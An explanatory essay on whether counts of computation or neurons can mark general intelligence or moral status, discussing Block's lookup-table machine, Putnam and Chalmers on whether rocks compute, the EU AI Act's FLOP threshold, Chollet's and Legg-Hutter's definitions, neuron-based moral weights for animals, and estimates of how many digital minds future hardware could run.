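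This is strong evidence that computation and performance are correlated. But the curve is smooth, so it has no natural place for a threshold. The constants apply to one training method and one kind of data, and with a better method, a model reaches the same loss with less computation. The formula predicts how well a model guesses text, but there is no similar formula for when it will be able to do a lawyer's job.

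The threshold can instead be set in "effective compute", which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If methods are now ten times as efficient, 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 10²⁵. This keeps the number's meaning more stable. However, researchers measure the efficiency gain by testing how well models perform, so the threshold then depends on measured capability, which it was supposed to replace.

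Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, but to decide which models deserve closer attention rather than to define intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it as technology develops. The threshold is practical because a company can estimate training compute before it has a finished model to test. Its match with Cannell's figure for a human is a coincidence. With 52 billion active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 32 trillion tokens. News.at notes that Mistral's documents don't state how the law classifies the model.

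## Conceptual arguments about operation counts and general intelligence

Comparisons between machines can show that a particular threshold, such as 10¹⁶, is wrong, but they can't show that nobody will find a better one. Several conceptual arguments are meant to support that stronger conclusion, and most of them don't depend on an estimate of how much a brain computes.

### Operations that do nothing

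The simplest argument has two premises:

1. A computer can run an empty loop, which adds one to a counter and starts again, as fast as its hardware allows.
2. A computer that runs only an empty loop isn't intelligent, however fast it runs.

Both premises are hard to deny. If they are true, no number of operations per second is sufficient for intelligence, not even de Garis's 10⁴⁰.

A defender who counts only useful operations might call an operation useless if removing it would leave the output unchanged. By this definition, the empty loop performs no useful operations. But the definition looks too strict when applied to a machine that the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). The machine works out whether a number is prime by an exhaustive calculation, then outputs zero whatever the answer is. Every step of the calculation could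 be removed without changing the output, yet the machine does test for primes.

The defender could instead count the fewest operations that would produce the same behaviour by any method. That number may be tiny because, as *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out, a table of stored answers reduces computing to a minimum if there is enough memory.

### Block's conversation machine

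The best-known table of this kind comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type.

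He imagines programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping only those in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might ask what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

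This machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. If he is right, sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces that behaviour.

The machine also poses a problem for measuring intelligence by counting operations. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour's test. A machine that checked them one at a time could need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ operations for a single reply. If the list were in alphabetical order, the machine could keep halving the part it had to search, and about 5,000 comparisons would be enough for the whole hour, or fewer than two per second. The judge could get the same replies either way, so the operation count would mostly reflect how the programmers had arranged the list.

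Nobody could build such a machine, since 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Block answers that it only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence means. This answer works against a definition of intelligence, but a compute threshold can also be a practical claim that any machine people could build needs a certain amount of computation to hold a conversation, which Block's machine doesn't refute.

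Other philosophers dispute what the machine lacks. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block's paper also describes a robot with a stored response to every possible series of sights and sounds. This criticism might not apply to the robot, because its behaviour isn't only linguistic.

Block's paper also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to control a robot, which behaves exactly as that person would. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. That is much more doubtful, because the simulation would include everything the person's neurons do, and supporters of brain emulation would expect it to have a mind. Still, the two examples show that machines can behave the same way while using very different amounts of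 computation. At Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed level, simulating the brain alone takes 10⁴³ FLOP/s, while the sorted list could hold the same conversation with two comparisons a second.

### What the size of the table shows

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that the table is so large because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. On Block's figures, each extra sentence multiplies the number of entries by 10¹⁵.

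Aaronson discusses a common response to thought experiments of this kind. If a program passed the test and was small enough to build, the natural explanation for its small size would be that it contains abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, passing with few resources is evidence of a mind, which is nearly the opposite of a compute threshold. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but is reluctant to make efficiency a criterion for having a mind.

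Aaronson also argues that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth in computation is large enough to matter philosophically. A method with polynomial growth might take *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, which is 10,000 steps when *n* is 100. A method with exponential growth might take 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for the same problem. He considers this gap a principled one, while a small gap, such as that between *n* and 2*n* steps, depends too much on technology and on how the analyst models the computer.

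By this standard, the factor of three between chimpanzees and humans is a small gap. De Garis's factor of 10²⁴ is much larger but still a fixed multiple, and it doesn't measure how much more computation either system's methods need as problems get harder.

One could therefore define intelligence as sensible behaviour produced without exponential growth in computation. Block objects that human brains might not meet this definition. They may use methods that do require exponentially growing computation, and cope only because everyday problems are short enough. He also notes that anyone who adopts the definition has accepted his main point, since the definition depends on how a system works internally.

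### Whether a rock computes

All of these arguments assume that a computer's operations are there to be counted. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam gave an argument that threatens this assumption:

1. An object performs a computation if its physical states correspond to the steps of the computation in the right order.
2. With suitable labels, the states of almost any object correspond to the steps of any computation.
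3. Therefore almost any object performs every computation.

Chalmers illustrates this with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. If we call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its states in the other three minutes "B", the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, like a simple machine that alternates between two states. The steps don't have to last a minute. If we divided each second into 10¹⁶ parts, the rock would match the usual figure for the human brain's operations per second.

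John Searle similarly claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. He concluded that computation depends on the observer and isn't part of physics.

Chalmers rejects the first premise. He argues that the object must be organised so that each state reliably causes the next, and that matching a sequence that happened to occur isn't enough. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. A program also specifies what would happen in situations that never arise on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those instructions.

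Chalmers then tries to rescue Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a mark with many possible positions. The clock guarantees the sequence of states, and the mark's other positions can stand for states that the program never reached. With these additions, the rock performs every computation that takes no input. He concludes that such computations are too simple to describe a mind. Even allowing inputs isn't quite enough, because an object that behaves correctly and records its inputs can still satisfy the definition too easily.

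He solves this by describing a computation as many parts that change together according to rules. An object performs the computation only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the object, and the regions would affect one another as the rules require, whatever states they are in. A fake can meet this condition only by storing the whole previous state in every part. No rock does this, because a fake with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5×10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

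Chalmers admits that these impossible giants still satisfy his definition, which needs a further condition to exclude them. But his reply seems to succeed for real objects.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open system goes through the same series of states as a given program on one particular run. A count of operations per second records only what happened, and a rock can match that record. To exclude the rock, we have to add to the count the sensible requirement that an event is an addition only if other numbers would have produced a different sum.

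Even on Chalmers's account, an object has no single operation count. He accepts that one object can perform several computations at once, and he expects that the brain does so at different levels of detail. The number of operations is therefore objective only after someone has chosen which computation to count. He also thinks that a computer running two suitable AI programs might have two minds. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* treats cases like this as a problem for the view that performing the right computation is enough to have a mind. A count for the whole machine would combine the two minds' operations, even if neither mind could use the other's.

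### Running a dog's mind faster

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. His question suggests this argument:

1. Running a mind faster increases its operations per second but doesn't change what it could eventually work out.
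2. A dog could never work out some of the things that people can, however long it had.
3. Therefore a mind can exceed any number of operations per second and still be unable to think as people do.

A dog's brain has roughly a sixteenth the mass of a human's. If computation is proportional to brain mass, a dog's mind running sixteen times faster would pass a human-level threshold. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of a dog's life would take less than nine hours.

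Vinge calls a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", which is more than an increase in speed. He thinks the difference is profound but finds it hard to say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

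The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which rests on intuition because nobody has watched a dog learn for a thousand years. The premise is still plausible, since dogs have lived together for thousands of years without inventing arithmetic, although each dog has had only a short life to try. The ABAB example also supports it, because extra speed doesn't enlarge a mind's memory.

On some tasks, though, time can replace ability. Anyone can open a safe with a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 combinations, which takes under three hours at one per second. This works because the person can list every possibility and tell when the door opens. But each extra digit multiplies the time by ten, so someone working a million times faster could search only six more digits in the same time.

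People can also substitute time for ability by following written instructions. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand. By following a chess program, they could play as well as it does without understanding the moves. At Moravec's rate for people, under one instruction per second (a millionth of a MIPS), a person would need over three million years to do what a machine as fast as his estimate for the brain does in one second.

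A person can in principle imitate any computer, because a person can follow arbitrary instructions and store intermediate results. A dog can't, even though its brain performs far more than one operation per second by any estimate. Someone also has to write the instructions, and a thousand years of sped-up thinking might not help a mind that couldn't do that.

Bostrom argues that a fast mind might eventually invent a smarter one, and would then have access to everything the smarter mind could do. He allows that ordinary humans may be in the same position. This weakens the contrast between speed and quality for minds that can do research, but not for the dog, which would have to make the first discovery itself.

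### Where general intelligence might begin

A sharp lower boundary for general intelligence would be a natural place for a threshold. Writers on AI have proposed at least three such boundaries, mostly in online debates.

Some writers place the threshold for general intelligence near the human level. They describe general intelligence as the ability to form a new concept and immediately use it in a plan. For example, if you forgot noughts and crosses, and someone then told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game. On this view, other animals learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens, and planning with new concepts is only worthwhile for a mind that already has a detailed understanding of the world.

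*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* quotes a defender of a sharp boundary, who predicts that without one, animals would vary much more in their abilities, humans would be worse at applying what they know in new situations, and more of the world would be incomprehensible to us. These predictions don't clearly support a sharp boundary, because crows, apes and bees already vary a great deal in ability, and much of the world was incomprehensible to people until they had accumulated knowledge over many generations.

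The cat's level comes from an imaginary history, written as if in 2031, in the forum thread *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?* In this story, an AI proves in 2030 that true general intelligence is impossible much below the scale of a cat's brain and very difficult below a human's, but no such proof exists. The story compares the number of parameters in a neural network with the number of synapses in a brain, and gives a cat about 32 trillion synapses and a human 100 trillion.

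A better argument for putting the boundary below the human brain is that evolution works by trial and error, so the first generally intelligent animal probably did not have the smallest brain capable of general intelligence. A well-designed system might need only a tenth as much computation. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support choosing cats in particular, and it depends on the assumption that the boundary is an amount of computation.

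On a third view, the only sharp threshold is one of architecture. A system that combines a memory with a set of rules for reading and changing it can run programs that a simpler system can't. Given unlimited memory, even the simplest such systems can carry out any computation. This threshold is very low. Many animals seem to have both working memory and flexible control, and engineers built computers with this architecture in the 1940s. Systems above the threshold improve through more memory, better methods and more knowledge.

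The architectural view explains why early computers were not intelligent despite being general-purpose. It also explains why generality doesn't require many operations, since a machine's speed doesn't determine whether it has the right architecture. Moravec notes that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one built for a single task.

The weakness of this view is that it attributes the human lead to language and culture, which leaves open why only humans developed them to this extent. Supporters of a human-level boundary answer that language requires the special ability. Others suggest that human hands made intelligence unusually useful, so that small advantages in thinking and teaching could build on each other. Nobody has found evidence that settles this.

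Treating general intelligence as a yes-or-no property is also a problem in this debate. A loose definition includes most mammals, which can find their way around unfamiliar places and solve many kinds of problem. A strict definition, such as the ability to understand anything, may exclude people. A definition that includes every human and no other animal needs an independent reason for drawing the line there.

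### The elephant objection

Some of the same writers think humans, elephants and other mammals share one general method of learning and differ mainly in capacity. They cite Herculano-Houzel's description of the human brain as an enlarged primate brain. Jeff Hawkins, who works on theories of the cortex, argues that the human brain grew too quickly for evolution to have redesigned its circuits. He thinks evolution mostly made many more copies of an existing unit, the cortical column.

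If brain capacity were enough to produce technology, elephants should have developed it before humans. Their brains are larger than human brains, and they have apparently had large brains for around 20 million years, about a hundred times as long as modern humans have existed.

Those who think humans and other animals share a learning method reply that many human societies have never built rockets either, although their members have the same brains as rocket engineers. A lack of technology is therefore poor evidence about a brain. This is a fair point about rockets but a less convincing one about technology in general, because every known human society has a language and makes tools with several parts, while no elephant society does. Elephants also differ from humans in having only a trunk to work with and far fewer cortical neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning method.

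Yudkowsky challenges the evidence that human brains and other animals' brains compute by the same method. He argues that researchers who can measure only a brain's neuron count and energy use will conclude that the human brain is special only in size, because they couldn't have detected a difference in the fine wiring. He suggests looking instead at how much an animal's lineage gained from larger brains. Large dinosaurs apparently gained little, which he takes as a sign that their brains made poor use of extra neurons.

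The dinosaur evidence is weak because we know little about dinosaurs' abilities, and because crows, which descend from dinosaurs, do very well with small brains. But Yudkowsky's main point is sound. We can't infer a brain's algorithm from its neuron count, just as we can't infer which program a computer is running from the size of its memory. Neuron counts also don't show that the algorithms differ, so Hawkins could be right that they are the same, but he would need evidence about circuits and behaviour to establish it.

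### Vague boundaries and real breaks

There can be a real difference between having general intelligence and lacking it, even if it has no exact starting point. *AGI is Here* borrows an analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends hike up a mountain into a cloud. The mist is light at first, but eventually they can hardly see. No single step took them into the cloud, but they now need to rope themselves together, which they didn't need to do at the bottom.

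Unlike chimpanzees, humans can prove theorems, even though they evolved gradually from ancestors they share with chimpanzees and probably no generation was the first to have general intelligence.

The analogy also shows what is wrong with a compute threshold. Hikers could define the cloud as everything above 1,500 metres, and on some days this would work quite well. On days when the cloud lifted, the definition would count people in bright sunshine as being inside it. The definition fails because height only sometimes corresponds to how far the hikers can see, which is what they care about, so a less precise figure wouldn't help. An operation count can fail in the same way when a better method changes how much computation a task needs.

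A true break would look more like boiling. At normal pressure, water warms steadily to 100 °C and then turns into steam, which takes up more than a thousand times the space. If minds had such a break, scores on many unrelated tasks would rise sharply at about the same capacity. The jump would appear in different families of animals and on different scoring systems, and someone could explain why it happened at that capacity.

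The choice of scoring system matters because a pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Success on one step improves by less than a quarter, while success on the whole task rises more than eightfold. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden new abilities reported in language models came from scoring of this kind. The jump may still matter to anyone who needs the whole task done.

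Aaronson's distinction suggests another kind of break, between methods whose number of operations grows exponentially with the length of the problem and methods whose number grows polynomially. The two might perform equally well on short problems, but the exponential method soon becomes useless on longer ones. This would be a difference in kind, whatever unit of computation we chose. But it would be a difference between methods, and two brains of the same size could use methods of different kinds.

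### Definitions based on performance and learning

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × the agent's expected score

An environment here is anything that gives the agent information and rewards in response to its actions, such as a game or a maze. The score runs from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

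If there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others would get a total of 0.250. A generalist that scores 0.9 in all three would get only slightly more, 0.254. The full definition includes infinitely many environments, which makes narrow skill less valuable, but it still weights the simplest ones heavily.

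Nobody can apply the definition exactly, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure *K*. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unsuitable choice of language can drastically change how agents rank. To compare elephants with people, researchers would still have to choose a limited set of tasks, and fair tasks are difficult to design.

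The formula has no term for computation, so an agent gets the same score whether it uses ten operations per decision or 10⁴⁰. This avoids the problems of compute thresholds, but it also means a large enough version of Block's table would rank as highly as a mind that worked everything out for itself.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, offered a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. As *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* puts it, a calculator is superintelligent on the wrong benchmark. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

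generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system and its developers prepared for. Block's table scores zero because its programmers anticipated every conversation.

This measure suits animal experiments better than Legg and Hutter's, since researchers already count how many trials an animal needs. On the odd-one-out task described by Cantlon and Piantadosi, six-year-olds needed 96 trials and chimpanzees 2,208. If both started with the same relevant knowledge, the children learned 23 times as efficiently. But the children almost certainly started with more, because they already had language and years of teaching. Prior knowledge is the hardest term in the formula to estimate, since nobody knows how to measure what either species has inherited through evolution.

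Chollet's measure can also reverse a ranking based on performance. The image classifier that guicost compared with honeybees was more accurate, but the bees needed orders of magnitude less practice. Chollet's formula counts information but not computation, though he mentions that a definition could also include computation, time and energy. If the formula included computation, a system that used more operations to learn the same skill would get a lower score.

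## Using brain computation to rank moral status

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not settle which beings have moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. A dog can't do algebra, but kicking it is wrong because the kick hurts the dog. If an animal or a machine performs fewer operations than some human-level threshold, we need a further argument to conclude anything from that about how people may treat it.

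Brain computation could matter morally in two ways. It could be a multiplier, so that the same improvement in welfare counts for more in a being with a more powerful brain. It could also set a threshold above which a being has full protection, such as a right not to be killed for the benefit of others. The multiplier has been used more in practice, because people who compare charities or farming policies need numerical weights for animals' welfare, and some of them use neuron counts.

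### Neuron counts as a multiplier

Adam Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, examines this method for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. In its simplest form, the method is:

value of a change = individuals affected × welfare gained by each × (neurons in the species ÷ neurons in a human)

In his example, one policy raises the welfare of ten people from six to eight on a ten-point scale, and another does the same for 5,000 chickens. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, which has 220 million:

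- people: 10 × 2 = 20 units
- chickens: 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 ≈ 25.6 units

Shriver gives the chickens 12.82 units and concludes that the people should come first, but he leaves out the two points each chicken gains. By his own numbers the chickens should come first, as they would whenever the policy helped more than 3,900 of them.

The best argument for the method is that it improves on economists' cost-benefit analyses of policy, which normally give animals no weight. If a pig's welfare matters even slightly, a rough positive number is probably closer to the truth than zero. Neuron counts also rank familiar animals in the order most people expect, with humans first, then chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies.

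Some decisions can be made without knowing an animal's moral weight accurately. Scott Alexander estimated that his diet killed about 0.3 cows and 42 chickens a year, and that replacing the chicken with beef would kill 0.6 cows and no chickens. He assumed that a cow has about six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken. If each cow therefore counts as six chickens, the switch reduces the total from 43.8 chicken-equivalents to 3.6. Beef would remain the better choice unless a cow counted for more than 140 chickens.

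Neurons can also be counted in principle, but researchers have not counted them in many farmed animals. The forum post *neuron count based measures may currently underweight* advises animal advocates to be very sceptical of existing figures for farmed fish and to consider paying for new counts.

### Whether more neurons mean more experience

Shriver assumes that moral weight depends on conscious experiences that feel good or bad. A neuron count is then useful only if animals with more neurons tend to have more of these experiences, or stronger ones.

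Adding neurons to a brain doesn't necessarily change what it does. Shriver imagines replacing one direct connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before, so it would be strange if it mattered 62.5% more. A defender of neuron counts can answer that growing brains prune away useless neurons, so real animals rarely have such chains. This is a reasonable defence of neuron counts as a rough guide, but anyone who makes it accepts that what matters is the work neurons do.

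Studies of human pain don't show a simple relationship between pain and the amount of brain tissue or activity either. People with chronic pain often have less tissue in the regions involved in pain. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise from brain scans whether someone was in physical pain, and it was right over 90% of the time. It relied on some areas becoming less active and others more active. But people's brains differ far less from one another than from a chicken's, so these studies can't rule out a relationship across species.

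Another argument for neuron counts is that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. The second premise is weaker, since few people think a professor's toothache matters more than a child's. Intelligence can also reduce suffering. A patient who understands that an injection will soon be over may find it easier to bear than a dog does.

A more promising idea is that extra neurons make experience richer. Someone with a fine palate may notice more flavours in a blueberry than other people do, yet enjoy it no more. On Shriver's assumptions, the range from the worst feeling to the best is what matters. Drawing on the philosopher Henry Shevlin, he considers two possibilities, that more neurons might allow finer distinctions within the same range or that they might widen it. Only a wider range would allow greater suffering and greater joy, and nobody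 has shown that extra neurons produce one.

Some argue that the scale of feeling is equally long in every animal that can feel. The philosopher Tatjana Višak suggests that feelings track how good or bad an animal's situation is for its survival and reproduction, compared with its other options. By this standard, a beetle about to die is in as bad a situation as a person about to die. This assumes that animals evolved to feel equal dangers equally strongly. That assumption is no better established than the neuron theory, but the argument shows how much one must assume to use the multiplier.

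Feeling pain presumably takes some minimum number of neurons, because an animal has to represent its body, register how intense the damage is and connect this to its behaviour. But if these abilities are what matter, researchers can test for them directly, and small-brained animals often pass.

Counting operations instead of neurons would not fix the method. Shriver thinks the best measure would be the information-processing capacity of the relevant parts of the brain, which depends on connections, firing rates and metabolism as well as the number of neurons. Nobody can measure all of this for a whole brain. He recommends using neuron counts as part of a combined score, alongside evidence about particular abilities, which seems about right.

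### An elephant's weight under three counts

The choice of neurons can reverse a decision. Suppose a fixed budget could treat either ten elephants or twenty people for the same painful illness, and each patient would gain two units of welfare. The people gain 40 units in total. The elephants' total depends on which neurons we count:

| Neurons counted | Elephant | Human | Weight of one elephant | Gain for ten elephants |
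|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion | 3.0 | 60 |
| Cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion | 0.34 | 7 |
| Outside the cortex and cerebellum | About 0.7 billion | About 0.7 billion | 1 | 20 |

The money should go to the elephants under the whole-brain count and to the people under either of the other counts, though those two favor the people by very different margins.

Most of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which probably contributes little to how its life feels, so the weight of 3 is implausible. The cortical weight of 0.34 may not be right either. Researchers favour cortical neurons because they seem to predict cognitive ability, but an animal's cognitive ability may be a poor guide to how much its injuries hurt. Some neuroscientists think that basic feelings arise mainly in older structures beneath the cortex. If so, the last row is the most relevant,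 and an elephant's pain would count about as much as a person's.

### The consistency problem

A line avoids the need for exact weights, since a being only has to be above it. However, it is difficult to draw one that excludes other animals and includes all humans. To exclude gorillas, it would have to be at least this high:

| Measure | Line needed to exclude gorillas | Humans below the line |
|---|---|---|
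| Brain mass | 574 g | Newborns, at under 400 g |
| Total neurons | 33 billion | A woman born without a cerebellum, at about 17 billion |
| Cortical neurons | 9 billion | People with only one cerebral hemisphere, at about 8 billion |

Elephants still pass the first two lines. The last figure assumes that the remaining hemisphere has the usual number of neurons. Converting the measure into operations per second doesn't help. If computation is proportional to brain mass and an adult human performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, a human newborn performs about 2.5×10¹⁵, slightly fewer than an adult chimpanzee.

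The difficulty is that these three claims can't all be true:

1. Any being below the line lacks full moral status.
2. Some humans are below the line.
3. All humans have full moral status.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in terms of cognitive abilities rather than brain measures. Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, considers people born with abilities and potential no higher than those of some animals. The philosophers who first raised such cases wanted to change how humans treat animals. They took for granted that killing or experimenting on these people would be wrong, and argued that allowing the same treatment of animals with similar abilities is inconsistent. But someone who finds that treatment of animals acceptable could use the same argument to question the moral status of disabled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia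 of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, some critics find the comparisons with animals unnecessary and offensive.

A line based on computation would also exclude people who have the abilities that the brain measures were supposed to indicate. The woman born without a cerebellum lived a fairly ordinary life, and people with one hemisphere can too, so a line based on ability would include them.

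### Replies from species and potential

One reply is that all humans have full status because they belong to a species whose members can typically reason. This view covers newborns and people with severe disabilities, and it fits how most people think. But its defenders need to explain why an individual's status should depend on what other members of its species can do. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so*, imagines giving a sheep the mental powers of a human. It would still be a sheep, but it would surely deserve the same protection as a person.

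Supporters of the reply can accept this by saying that being human is sufficient but not necessary for full status. Others base moral status on relationships. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, defends the equal status of people with such disabilities and rejects McMahan's view that only an individual's own psychological capacities matter. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* argues that both sides ultimately rely on deep convictions about who must belong to the community of equals. None of these replies bases status on computation, so a person would have full status however few operations their brain performed.

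An appeal to potential stays closer to the idea of a threshold. A newborn will normally grow into an adult who is well above it, while a chimpanzee won't. This gives people a strong reason to protect a child's future. But the potential to become something doesn't usually bring the rights that come with being it. A medical student may well become a surgeon, but hospitals don't let her operate yet. The appeal also doesn't cover people whose permanent disabilities keep them below the threshold.

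A criterion based on potential may also include too much. If a future treatment could give a chimpanzee human abilities, then chimpanzees would have the potential for them too. A defender could count only potential that develops without outside intervention, but a premature baby may need a great deal of intervention to survive. The problem is worse for machines, because a computer running an empty loop has the potential to run any program that fits in its memory.

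### Equality above a minimum

Even if someone finds a defensible threshold, it may seem odd that moral status should jump there and then stay the same for everyone above it. If reasoning gives people their moral status, better reasoners should apparently have higher status.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used the idea of a range property to explain how people can be owed equal justice even though their capacities differ. A range property depends on something that varies by degree, but everything that has the property has it equally. For example, points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls thought that people are owed equal justice because they have, at least to a minimum degree, a conception of what is good for them and a sense of justice. In his view, a finer sense of justice doesn't give someone a greater claim to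 just treatment.

The circle analogy shows that a threshold can be consistent with equality, but we need a separate reason to care more about being inside the circle than about the distance from the centre. Rawls's reason is that anyone who meets the minimum can understand fair rules and keep to them, which is enough to take part in a just society. The philosopher Ian Carter later offered another reason, which is that respecting people involves declining to grade their inner abilities once they have passed the minimum. Rawls included infants because they have the capacity to follow fair rules in undeveloped form, but he admitted that people who permanently lack it may present a difficulty.

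A compute threshold could also be a range property, with every system above 10¹⁶ operations per second having equal status. This is hard to justify because nothing in particular becomes possible at 10¹⁶, and a supercomputer forecasting the weather would have the same status as every other system above the threshold.

### Beings far above humans

If personhood is a range property, even an enormously superior mind would have the same moral status as any other person. Allen Buchanan defends this conclusion for people whose abilities have been enhanced by technology. He defines a person as a being that can act for reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable in turn. On his account, improving these abilities makes someone a better reasoner but doesn't raise their moral status. By the same reasoning, one of de Garis's godlike machines, if it were a person, would have no stronger moral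 claim than anyone else.

Agar thinks a moral status higher than that of humans is possible. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement matters, from a weak one, above which moderate improvements make no difference but large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds. Two students in the intermediate class may differ in their Spanish and still get the same lessons, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. All humans could belong to one class with another above it. This is a good reply to Buchanan, because existing people could be equal under either kind of threshold.

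If persons already have a right not to be sacrificed, it is harder to say what more the higher class would be entitled to. According to Agar, McMahan answers that this right has degrees. Most people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear power plant if nothing else could save a whole town. If saving a million people would justify sacrificing one ordinary person, it might still be wrong to sacrifice a being with higher status to save them.

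Agar argues by induction that there is a moral status higher than that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, so the unlimited space of possible minds probably includes another level. He thinks humans can't describe it because fully understanding the abilities involved would mean having them. He concludes that we should defer to more intelligent beings about it, much as students defer to better mathematicians.

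Three levels are not many to generalise from. More importantly, each step up involves a new kind of ability. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons can give and demand reasons. This suggests that a fourth level would require another new kind of ability, which a mind that merely performed more operations might not have. The comparison with mathematicians is also generous, because the more intelligent beings would have a large stake in the question they were judging. Agar assumes that they would be sincere, but sincere people can still be biased in their own favour. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* defends a stronger conclusion than Agar's, that a respect-based view like Buchanan's actually implies higher status for radically enhanced persons.

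Agar concludes that creating such beings would be wrong. People experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and they give the treatments to humans first. Beings above us might be entitled to use us the same way, even if they behaved with perfect justice. Since nobody has a duty to create such beings, we can avoid the danger by not creating them.

The argument works only if humans are right to treat monkeys as they do. Agar thinks this treatment is permissible and infers that a higher being could justly experiment on humans. Someone persuaded by the consistency problem would reject experiments on monkeys, and would then have no reason to accept that inference. They would still have reason to fear such a being, because it might act unjustly.

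### Counting possible digital minds

Ethicists can also use computation to estimate how many minds there might be. Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), also written for Rethink Priorities, does this for AI systems. He defines a digital mind by observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, learning, and flexible intelligence. A system doesn't need all five, and it only has to appear to have a trait for that trait to count. He leaves open whether such systems have experiences.

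The number of operations isn't among the traits. Shiller uses it only to work out how many minds the world's AI hardware could run:

number of minds = total FLOP/s × share used for digital minds ÷ FLOP/s needed for one mind

In his moderate scenario, the hardware can perform about 3.25×10²⁵ FLOP/s by 2050. If 0.1% of this goes to digital minds, the result depends on what one mind needs:

| Basis for one mind | FLOP/s | Minds running at once |
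|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain, from Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Parts of the human brain used for thinking | 10¹⁴ | 325 million |
| Llama-2 7B, a small language model, at 100 tokens per second | 1.4×10¹² | 23 billion |
| Mouse brain, scaled by neurons | 10¹² | 32 billion |

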